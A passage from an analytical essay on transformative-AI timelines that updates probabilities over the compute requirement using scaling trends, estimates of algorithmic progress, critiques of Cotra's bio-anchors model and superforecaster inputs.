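| Median | $200 billion | 2.6 × 10^29 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^30 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

The conservative scenario already looks too low, since the New Carlisle site alone cost $35 billion. The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts for all training runs together, far more than the expected supply, and Epoch AI considers it unlikely. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still expects compute growth to continue until the end of the decade. It lists a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

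One forum commenter, writing before GPT-5 came out, was more pessimistic and thought that only 2 to 3 OOMs of scaling were left unless AI became dramatically more capable. Grok 4 has already used up 1.4 of those OOMs, counting from GPT-4. A leading company's entire stock of machines at the end of 2026 could reach 3.2 OOMs above GPT-4, slightly more than the commenter allowed. But the commenter's exception for dramatically more capable AI matters here, because companies could buy that many machines only after customers began paying for AI on a very large scale.

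These forecasts bring the two limits in the knife-edge argument closer together. If ordinary investment reaches 5.9 OOMs above GPT-3 in 2030 and a state that took all of America's AI power could reach 6.7, the gap is only 0.8 OOMs, compared with 3 on Jones's figures. A maximal project would then add much less than it would have in 2020, because companies would already have achieved most of the OOMs a state could reach.

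After that, neither companies nor states could scale up nearly as fast. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so matching the progress of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. Developers would also have run out of new human-written text by then. The exact dates depend on how long investors keep paying, but compute growth has to slow once AI investment is a large share of the economy, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

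## What has the growth in compute since 2020 done to the three probabilities?

Every training run that fails to produce TAI rules out some small values of R. Developers have trained models far larger than GPT-3, so a forecaster who spread probability over the OOMs above it in 2020 should by now have lowered the probability of the low case. The size of that reduction depends on whether better algorithms count towards the OOMs already used, and on how much evidence the absence of TAI provides while AI systems are improving quickly.

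### Removing the values that developers have tried

Suppose that developers have used k OOMs beyond GPT-3 without producing TAI. The forecaster deletes the probability below k and scales up the rest until it adds up to 100% again. With F(x) as the probability that R is x or less, a range from a to b that lies above k gets

(F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(k)).

If k falls inside the range, k takes the place of a.

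Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 puts k at 3.2. A forecaster who spread 80% of their probability evenly over 12 OOMs gave each OOM 6.7%. AGI did not arrive in the first 3.2 OOMs, which held 21%, so 79% remains. The low case has only its last 1.8 OOMs left, which held 12%, so its probability falls from 33% to 15% after dividing by the remaining 79%. The middle case rises from 13% to 17%, and the high case from 53% to 68%.

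This calculation includes only physical compute. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year for five years, they added 5 × log10(3) = 2.4 OOMs, which raises k to 5.6 in effective compute. The low case then has a probability of zero. The middle case has 1.4 of its OOMs left and a probability of 15%, and the high case has the remaining 85%.

The table applies both counts to some of the earlier beliefs. Each cell gives the low, middle and high cases in that order. The figures are illustrative and assume that TAI has not arrived.

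| Belief about R in 2020 | Before any update | 3.2 OOMs used | 5.6 OOMs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% spread evenly over 0–12 | 33 / 13 / 53% | 15 / 17 / 68% | 0 / 15 / 85% |
| 50% spread evenly over 0–12 | 21 / 8 / 71% | 9 / 10 / 82% | 0 / 8 / 92% |
| Normal, mean 6, standard deviation 3 | 37 / 26 / 37% | 24 / 32 / 45% | 0 / 33 / 67% |
| Normal, mean 6, standard deviation 1 | 16 / 68 / 16% | 16 / 68 / 16% | 0 / 76 / 24% |
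| Cotra | 4 / 6 / 90% | 2 / 6 / 92% | 0 / 5 / 95% |
| Kokotajlo, 90% spread evenly | 39 / 16 / 45% | 19 / 21 / 60% | 0 / 20 / 80% |

Cotra's distribution hardly changes, because she never expected a run of this size to be enough, while Kokotajlo's changes a great deal. As compute grows, the probability of the middle case under the first belief rises to 20% at k = 5, then falls to zero at k = 7. Someone who thought the band improbable in 2020 has slightly more reason to take it seriously now.

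Larger runs can still be promising even though the low case has disappeared. The limits of 5 and 7 OOMs described what developers could reach with 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms let the same chips reach further. Suppose that one company could add 1.8 OOMs to Grok 4 and a maximal project could add 3. Counting from 5.6 OOMs, the first forecaster should then give a 19% probability that AGI is within the company's reach, 13% that only the maximal project could reach it, and 68% that neither could.

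The rule also assumes that if a training run doesn't produce TAI, its compute wasn't enough. But xAI trained Grok 4 as a commercial assistant, and a different design might have achieved more with the same compute. A system might also be capable of transforming the economy before enough copies are running for anyone to notice. If there is only an 80% chance that TAI would have appeared by now given an R below 5.6, the forecaster should keep a fifth of the probability originally assigned to that range. The split then becomes 10/14/76% instead of 0/15/85%. If the chance is 50%, it becomes 20/14/66%.

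### How fast algorithms have improved

A common estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated threefold.

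The agreement is less impressive than it looks because *The Price of Progress* measured how efficiently finished models run, whereas R is about training. The paper tracked the cost of running models on benchmarks, compared only open models to remove the effects of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by Anson Ho, found that estimates of gains in training efficiency have error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Researchers typically measure how much less compute later models needed to reach a given level of ability, or they fit a statistical model to compute, ability and release dates. Both methods suffer from a shortage of data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a fivefold gain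 every month, or 244 million times a year.

The statistical models also have problems. One of Ho's papers assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Dividing threefold annual growth by nine, measured in OOMs, gives about 13% a year.

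Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a common scale. Its main method gives sixfold progress a year, though other methods give tenfold or twentyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold. Ho's best guess, which includes training after the text-prediction stage, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, though he says his answer might vary from day to day.

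The next table shows how five years of growth at each rate would change the first forecaster's belief, starting from Grok 4's 3.2 physical OOMs. The last column shows the part of the high case beyond 12 OOMs, which was originally 20%.

| Efficiency gain per year | OOMs used (k) | Below 5 | 5 to 7 | Above 7 | Of which beyond 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.8 | 11% | 18% | 71% | 27% |
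| 2.2 times | 4.9 | 1% | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| 3 times | 5.6 | 0% | 15% | 85% | 32% |
| 6 times | 7.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| 10 times | 8.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 16 times | 9.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 52% |
| 60 times | 12.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If software progress is faster than about 2.3 times a year, R can no longer be in the band in the low case. If it is faster than about 5.8 times a year, the same is true in the middle case. Both rates are well inside Ho's interval, so whether R can still be in the band depends more on the rate of software progress, which is badly measured, than on how much compute anyone has bought.

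The bottom row is hard to believe, because it would mean that today's models match what researchers could have built in 2020 with a trillion times GPT-3's compute. Kokotajlo's five projects would then all be far less promising than he thought. The fastest rates more likely measure how little compute followers need to catch up. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. But as Epoch AI notes, distillation doesn't let the developer of the largest model reach higher abilities. Catch-up rates are therefore too high to use for k, which concerns the most advanced models.

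Ho doubts that new algorithms explain his own figure of tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be a million times as efficient, yet their designs are quite similar. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data. Some may also have come from changes whose efficiency gains grow with the size of the run. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, with later improvements included, the gain exceeds 20,000 times, or 2.2 times a year. This extends results from tiny models across about five OOMs, so it is suggestive at best.

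Most of that factor of 20,000 comes from two changes. One was the switch to the Transformer, which doesn't count towards k because GPT-3 was already a Transformer. The other was a better balance between parameters and data. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers recommended putting most extra compute into parameters. A run with Grok 4's compute that followed this advice would do no better than a well-balanced run with about a fiftieth of the compute, according to the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022.

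That one change is worth 1.7 OOMs, most of the 2.4 that threefold annual progress would give. It may have been a discovery, or it may have been an adjustment that a competent team would have made with the ideas of 2020. If it was an adjustment, the definition of R already includes it, k falls from 5.6 to 3.9, and the low case regains about 10%.

### What a count of training compute leaves out

GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. If training compute had kept growing about 100-fold per generation, GPT-5 would have taken 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text in pre-training. Developers had typically spent about 1% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training.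 Around September 2024, they found ways to make models reason at length using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts.

In Epoch AI's round-number example of the saving, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training and get the same performance as with $200 million and $2 million. On a chart of training compute, that appears as a drop of almost 1 OOM. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments.

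For a while, the largest models were not the best. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which puts them at most 2.3 OOMs above GPT-3, compared with 3.2 for Grok 4. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months. After that, further growth would require larger runs again.

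Larger runs have probably taken place since, but the evidence is informal. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* estimated about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud, based on the power and chips each company had. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3 × 10^27 for what is probably Mythos 5. That figure would raise k to 3.6 in physical compute and give the first forecaster a split of 12/18/70%. The commenter's estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic common in earlier runs, so the FLOP counts are not quite comparable. Estimates for individual models can also be very imprecise. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, almost an OOM.

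A model also learns much less per operation from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. In pre-training, it can learn something from every token, while in reinforcement learning it may work for a long time before it gets a single signal of whether it succeeded. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. Reinforcement learning could still produce large early gains because developers began with so little of it that multiplying it took very little compute. But its inefficiency makes the next order of magnitude of training compute hard to compare with the last.

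The count excludes the compute that a finished model uses on each answer. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that scaling up this compute changed the relationship on which Cotra's forecast relied. Developers used to improve a model by making it larger, which also increased the compute needed for each answer. Now they can also run it for longer on each answer. On some benchmarks, the resulting gain was as large as the one from the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

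A commenter replied that this is closer to a one-time boost. A developer pays for training once but for thinking on every task, and beyond some point it is cheaper to hire a person. That is a real limit if thinking longer is the only way to get better answers, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* offers some evidence that it isn't. In simulations of computer work, OpenAI's 2026 model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI ran the comparison itself.

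If thinking time can replace training compute, R has no single value, because the smallest sufficient training run depends on how much its owners will spend on running the model afterwards. A training run that is 1 OOM too small when each answer costs a cent might be enough when each answer costs ten dollars, at least for work worth that price.

### Does rapid progress mean that R was low?

The fact that TAI has not arrived yet leaves out most of what developers have learned since 2020. It would be equally true if the best system could barely write a paragraph or if it could do most of an engineer's job. If abilities rise quickly as k grows, a system that can do most of an engineer's job is strong evidence that the requirement is close, and it outweighs the evidence from TAI's absence that the requirement is far away.

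AI abilities have been rising quickly. The newsletter Latent Space reported at GPT-6 Astra's launch that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In the year to mid-2026, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very demanding code rose from about 2% to 8%, which Epoch AI interprets as a sign of help from AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an earlier forecast for 2026 from slightly slower progress than in 2025 to considerably faster progress, partly because AI has become more useful for AI research.

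Suppose these results are three times as likely if R is within 3 OOMs of today's k as they are if it is further away. The forecaster who was left with 15% in the band and 85% above it should then have 27% and 73%. Even this modest factor nearly doubles the probability of the middle case, but it is a guess, and there is no good way to measure it.

Some people think we have already passed the threshold. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that AGI had arrived. After using more than 20 billion tokens, Latent Space's testers described Astra as one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers.

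If Brockman is right and AGI is the threshold that matters, R lies between the compute used for Grok 4 and the compute used for Astra. If Astra took 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is only a guess, and algorithms improved threefold for a sixth year, then R is between 5.6 and 6.7 OOMs of effective compute. That is inside the supposedly improbable middle band. Getting there didn't take a maximal project, because better algorithms supplied almost half of the OOMs. In physical compute alone, the range is 3.2 to 3.8 OOMs, which would put R in the low case. So people who say that R turned out to be low may be describing the middle case measured in physical compute.

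The claim is premature for TAI, because AI has not yet transformed the economy, and it is doubtful for AGI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* listed a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One organisation's tasks aren't conclusive, but they show that a system can lead the benchmarks and still fall short at ordinary work. Developers may also optimise for the benchmarks, so the scores probably exaggerate how close the threshold is. A factor of three seems more reasonable than a factor of 30.

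### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

Cotra's model predicted AGI around 2050, and two retrospectives disagree about why that now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten argues that her main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. Her figures for spending and the price of compute were close to what happened, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI measured 3 times. Together with a few smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

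Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. She relied mainly on a study in which researchers retrained six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019. The last needed 44 times less compute than the first to reach the same accuracy, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system that nobody has built. She also thought that a transformative model might need separate advances in areas such as vision, language and movement.

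The adjustment went the wrong way, though the reasons for it were sensible. Astral Codex Ten explains that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and image recognition had become one. One reader suspected that social pressure had fixed the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have changed another input if this one had produced an embarrassingly early date. A reply pointed out that she had used the only suitable study available, so she had little room to choose.

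Astral Codex Ten also considers Cotra's shortest horizon refuted, because existing systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds and are still not AGI, but this conclusion is premature. Her short-horizon hypothesis concerned a brain-sized model, which would take 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, Grok 4 reached only about 10^29 FLOP of effective compute. The hypothesis would have failed a test by now only if algorithms had improved roughly sevenfold a year or more, which is close to the fastest rates in the table.

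*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that the error is in the estimate of how much compute AGI needs. It says this estimate is the hard part, and averaging several anchors doesn't help if the method that produced them has no connection to reality. It objects especially to the evolution anchor, more than 90% of which is computation by nematodes, a kind of worm. Astral Codex Ten had answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the forecast. That answer defends the average but doesn't show that the anchors near the middle are sound.

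*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* allows a comparison of the two errors by changing the growth rates and the requirement separately in Davidson's later model. The original version predicted that AI could do all economic tasks by about 2040. If effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the date moves to late 2034. Lowering only the requirement, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, moves it to 2032, and making both changes moves it to late 2028. The requirement therefore matters at least as much as the growth rate, but the evidence for lowering it is weaker. The lower figure combines a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks with Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute.

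Even this much lower requirement is 8.8 OOMs above GPT-3, and closer to 10 with 2020 algorithms, so full automation remains in the high case. By the same estimates, AI able to do a fifth of the tasks would need 4 OOMs less, or about 5.8 OOMs above GPT-3 with 2020 algorithms, which is inside the band.

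## What does each case imply about when transformative AI arrives?

To turn a belief about R into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how many OOMs of effective compute developers gain each year. At the pace of recent years, they would go from 5 to 7 OOMs in less than two years. If the pace slows once spending stops growing, the same two OOMs could take ten years.

### From orders of magnitude to years

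Besides the requirement, Cotra's forecast has three inputs: how much a developer will spend on the largest run, how much computation a dollar buys, and how efficient algorithms have become. Their product is the effective compute of the largest run. TAI becomes affordable in the first year when effective compute exceeds the requirement. It may arrive later, since somebody still has to decide to do the run and carry it out.

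If physical compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, developers gain

v = log10(c × a)

If training compute and algorithmic efficiency together grow by v OOMs a year, they cover a gap of R OOMs in R / v years. Epoch AI has measured about fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020, and its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that better training techniques and data reduce the compute needed about threefold each year. That makes v = log10(15), or about 1.2 OOMs a year. Five OOMs take a little over four years at that rate, and seven take just under six. Counting from mid-2020, the largest run would have entered the five-to-seven-OOM band in late 2024 and left it in mid-2026. At 0.2 OOMs a year, it would enter after 25 years and leave after 35.

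The same conversion works for a whole distribution. If k(t) is the number of OOMs gained by year t, the probability that TAI is affordable by then is F(k(t)), where F(x) is again the probability that R is x or less. A forecaster who spreads 80% probability evenly over 12 OOMs gives 33% to the first five and 47% to the first seven. At the faster pace, this means a 33% chance that TAI is affordable by late 2024 and a 47% chance by mid-2026. At the slower pace, TAI reaches those probabilities in 2045 and 2055.

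The pace of growth also determines how much disagreements about R matter. Two forecasters whose estimates differ by 3 OOMs are two and a half years apart if growth is 1.2 OOMs a year and 15 years apart if it is 0.2. Kokotajlo calculated that keeping Cotra's growth rates but raising the probability within 12 OOMs from her 50% to 80% would move the median from around 2050 to the late 2030s. With faster growth, the same change would move the date much less. At the 12-fold yearly growth used in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, even the conservative scenario of Davidson's model puts full automation in 2035, only nine years after the aggressive one.

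### A high chance each year, then a low one

The chance that TAI becomes affordable in a given year is roughly the probability the forecaster gives to each OOM, multiplied by the number of OOMs gained that year. At 6.7% per OOM, that is about 8% a year at the faster pace and 1.3% at the slower one. So the yearly chance can fall sharply just because growth has slowed, even with no new evidence about R.

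Spending on training has been rising much faster than the economy, so its growth has to slow. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes how Cotra projected this spending. She started from $1 billion for the largest run in 2025 and reasoned that a company could pay about $100 billion by 2040, given how much cash technology companies held and how much they could borrow. After that, she capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, by analogy with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, so it grew only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year.

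Growth of 3% a year adds just 0.01 OOMs a year. Cotra also assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, which adds 0.12, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, which adds 0.09 to 0.15. After spending reaches its cap, the total is 0.22 to 0.28 OOMs a year, so the slower pace in the example is close to her assumptions.

The timing model that Epoch AI built on its Direct Approach brings in the ceiling gradually. If investment would have been x without a limit and the limit is L, the model uses

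L × (1 − e^(−x/L)).

If spending without the limit would be only a tenth of the limit, the limit barely reduces it. If it would equal the limit, actual spending is 63% of the limit, and if it would be three times the limit, 95%. The limit is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% interval for it runs from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world product, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion for one training run at 2023 levels.

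With Epoch AI's default settings, this model gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The probability rises by about 8 percentage points a year from 2023 to 2030, then by 1.4 a year until 2050 and 0.1 a year for the rest of the century. The median is 2029, but the 90th percentile is 2084. Epoch AI presents these figures as implications of current trends, not as its own opinion, and they are sensitive to the settings. The version released in May 2023 had a median of 2036, before Epoch AI revised the growth rates and the compute requirement and fixed some bugs.

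The shape doesn't depend on Epoch AI's fairly low requirement. The table below uses the approximate version of Cotra's distribution, with its median near 10^35 FLOP, and assumes that developers have reached 6.7 OOMs of effective compute without producing TAI. That was the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, based on a guess about its size. If training runs reach Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030 and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute will be about 10.7 OOMs above GPT-3 by the end of 2030. The table gives the average chance of TAI per year, with two possible paces after 2030.

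| Pace after 2030 | 2027–2030 | 2031–2040 | 2041–2050 | Total by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 OOMs a year | 8.6% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 72% |
| 0.6 OOMs a year | 8.6% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 89% |

At the slower pace, transformative AI is about four times as likely to arrive in each of the next four years as in a given year in the 2030s, but the median arrival year is around 2037. In a front-loaded forecast like this, the most likely year can be much earlier than the median, so two people with the same forecast can seem to disagree if one quotes the most likely year and the other quotes the median.

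### This decade, or much later

In an addendum to *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses this shape to argue for short timelines. He used to be sceptical of them because it seemed unreasonable to single out the present decade when nobody knows what AGI takes. He changed his mind after spreading the probability over OOMs instead of years, because developers add OOMs much faster at some times than at others. Even in its heyday, Moore's law added only 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. He expected about 5 OOMs in the four years after GPT-4 and more than 10 over the 2020s.

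He gives three reasons why this can't last. Clusters costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion are close to the most that big companies can afford, and after that spending can grow only with the economy, at about 2% a year. Hardware has improved faster than Moore's law because designers have specialised chips for AI and moved to less precise arithmetic, and both gains run out. Algorithmic progress should also slow, because money and talent can't keep entering the field at the present rate once most of the suitable people already work in it. He concludes that if AGI doesn't arrive by the early 2030s, it may be a long way off.

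The argument is sound about the most likely date for AGI, because anyone who spreads probability evenly over OOMs and accepts the slowdown must give the years of fast growth the highest yearly chance. But Aschenbrenner concedes that the median date still depends on how hard AGI is. A forecaster who puts most of the probability beyond 12 OOMs can accept the argument and still think AGI is unlikely this decade. Aschenbrenner's own prediction of AGI by 2027 also depends on the premise that another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would be enough to reach it.

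The argument also resembles the knife-edge argument, with dates in place of OOMs. On this argument, TAI comes either during the ramp-up or long after it, and the years just after the ramp-up are unlikely because developers gain so little compute in them. Each slow year is unlikely on its own, but in the first row of the table, the twenty slow years from 2031 to 2050 together account for 37% of the probability, slightly more than the four fast years before them.

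### What algorithms do when spending stalls

Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic progress the hardest part of this to predict, and the length of the slow period depends mostly on it. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year after spending stalled, they would add 0.48 OOMs a year, and cheaper hardware would bring the total to about 0.6. Growth would then roughly halve instead of falling by four-fifths, and developers would cross a band of 2 OOMs in a little over three years. In the second row of the table, transformative AI is more likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the late 2020s, and "this decade or much later" becomes "this decade or the next".

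Progress can't continue at threefold a year forever. After thirty years it would total 14 OOMs, and training a model as good as GPT-3 would take fewer than two billion operations, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. Epoch AI's timing model therefore limits the total improvement after 2023. The limit, based on a poll of Epoch staff, has a median of about 5 OOMs and an 80% interval of roughly 2 to 12. At 0.48 OOMs a year, progress would reach the median limit around 2034.

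Progress might slow much sooner than that if it depends on compute, which researchers need to test their ideas in training runs. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model and GATE both treat compute for experiments as an input to research. Both convert research inputs into software efficiency with a semi-endogenous growth model, an economic model in which each improvement is harder to find than the last. In such a model, steady progress requires steadily growing inputs. Suppose that efficiency has been growing threefold a year because research inputs were growing threefold too. If spending then stalls, inputs grow only because compute gets cheaper, by about a third each year, and efficiency grows at the same rate. That adds 0.12 OOMs a year instead of 0.48, which brings the total back to about 0.25.

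Automation could counteract a slowdown in compute growth, because AI systems can supply much of the research labour. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that compute growth would start to slow in about four years, roughly when AI might be able to do month-long tasks and speed up AI research substantially. If both happen, the trends don't show whether overall progress will speed up or slow down. Extra researchers, human or AI, are less useful if they have to wait for the same computers, so a slowdown still seems more likely than not unless automated researchers turn out to be very good at choosing experiments.

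This uncertainty explains a dispute over Cotra's 2022 forecast. She gave TAI a 35% chance by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so the probability rises by almost 4 points a year in the late 2030s but only 1 point a year in the 2040s. One commenter found the drop surprisingly steep. It implies that if TAI hasn't arrived by 2040, there is only a 20% chance of it in the following decade, and the commenter expected much more. Cotra's figures make sense if compute has stopped growing by 2040 and algorithmic progress has slowed with it, but the commenter is right if algorithmic progress continues without that growth.

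### How tournament forecasters changed Cotra's dates

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants. Some of its questions were close to Cotra's three inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions) answered each of them. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and left her distribution over the compute requirement unchanged.

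| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| The price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better algorithms halve the compute needed every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the median moved from 2050 to about 2090. The median was about 2065 with the most aggressive of the superforecasters' plausible inputs and after 2100 with the most conservative. Most of the difference came from the growth rates of spending and hardware, especially spending. Spending that doubles every 2.5 years grows by 3 orders of magnitude in 25 years if nothing caps it, compared with 0.9 if it doubles every 8.4 years.

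The superforecasters' inputs also spread the probability more evenly over time. With Cotra's inputs, the chance that transformative AI has arrived rises by 1.9 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by 0.6 points a year in the second half of the century. With the superforecasters' inputs, it rises by about 0.8 points a year in both periods, because they didn't expect the rapid increase in spending that would make arrival more likely in the earlier period.

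The superforecasters' spending forecast was soon proved wrong. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million, already well above the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024, and by 2025 the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions. Cotra's $1 billion was too high, but probably nearer. Many participants had multiplied current costs by a modest factor, whereas Cotra had worked backwards from what companies could afford. The superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress was much closer to later measurements than Cotra's, though their question concerned only image recognition. Part of the gap on hardware was not real disagreement, because the superforecasters forecast the retail price of chips while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

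These outputs aren't the superforecasters' own timelines. Nobody asked them about the training requirement, and they would probably have rejected the model. When the organisers asked them directly, their median chance of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%. The same exercise with Epoch AI's model, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, gave 53%. Part of the gap may come from the definition, because the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. But the superforecasters also gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is inconsistent with their 3.75% chance by 2070, so the direct answers don't deserve much weight.

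### The date in each case

In the low case, ordinary scaling can reach TAI, and the date depends on when someone decides to pay for it. Developers can scale quickly when the hardware already exists, as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 shows. That jump added about 2 OOMs of compute in a year, and Situational Awareness describes it as a move from a small experiment to a whole data centre. A similar increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took almost three years, partly because OpenAI needed a new and much larger cluster.

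Today's equivalent of the low case is that TAI needs at most about 1.8 OOMs more compute than the largest known training run, which is roughly what one leading company could add with its existing machines. If TAI needs 1.5 OOMs more and a company uses all its machines, it could finish the training in about 100 days, not counting preparation. If effective compute instead grows by 1 OOM a year, as in the table, that level is 18 months away. If investors lost interest and compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress of threefold a year would still reach it in about three years. The decision to spend can therefore move the date by a few years at most while algorithms are improving this quickly. In 2020, when progress was slower, it could have moved the date by much more if investors had been equally uninterested.

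In the middle case, TAI needs more compute than one company could add, but no more than a maximal state project could. If TAI needs 2.5 OOMs more and a maximal project could add 3, a state could succeed at once while the company falls 0.7 OOMs short. But at 1 OOM a year the company would make up that shortfall in about eight months, which is probably less time than a state needs to pass the laws, take over the chips and assemble the staff. A maximal project brings the date forward only if it can get running before ordinary progress closes the gap. After spending has stalled, closing the same gap would take more than a year at 0.6 OOMs a year and three and a half years at 0.2, so whether anyone starts such a project matters most in that slow period.

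In the high case, the date depends on research and on cheaper hardware. A requirement 3 OOMs beyond a maximal project takes five years to reach at 0.6 OOMs a year and 15 at 0.2. One-off gains save the most time here, because an insight that saves 3 OOMs brings TAI forward by three years when developers gain 1 OOM a year and by 15 when they gain 0.2. Aschenbrenner's example of such a gain is letting models think for longer. In experiments with the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs more computation during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. He suggests that if language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs more thinking might be worth about 3 OOMs of training.

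A forecast based only on R and trends will tend to put the high case too late, because it leaves out discoveries that aren't on any trend. Astral Codex Ten credits Yudkowsky with this point. He expected that if deep learning wasn't going to pay off until the 2050s, people would find a different approach before then, so TAI could come early through either deep learning or a new approach. No such new approach has appeared so far, but even a small yearly chance of one would matter. In the first row of the table, TAI has a 57% chance of being affordable by 2040. Adding an independent 3% chance each year from 2031 of an entirely new method that works with existing hardware raises that to 68%. It also makes the drop after 2030 less steep, since such a discovery doesn't have to wait for larger training runs.

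## Would a later large-scale project make a larger and faster jump?

A project that starts later can buy more computation for the same money and use better algorithms. If the largest training runs have stayed small in the meantime, the first project to exploit those improvements might make several years of progress in one step. Some people cite this possibility as a reason not to pause AI development, and others have used it to defend building AGI early. The size of the jump depends on how much chips and algorithms improve while the large runs are paused.

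### Four years without larger runs

Suppose that developers train no new frontier models for four years. Meanwhile, computation gets 1.4 times cheaper each year and algorithms become three times as efficient. A run on the old budget then has

(1.4 × 3)^4 ≈ 311

times as much effective compute, or about 2.5 OOMs more. Better algorithms supply 1.9 of those OOMs and cheaper hardware supplies 0.6. Developers have recently been gaining about 1.2 OOMs in a whole year, so this would be a very large step.

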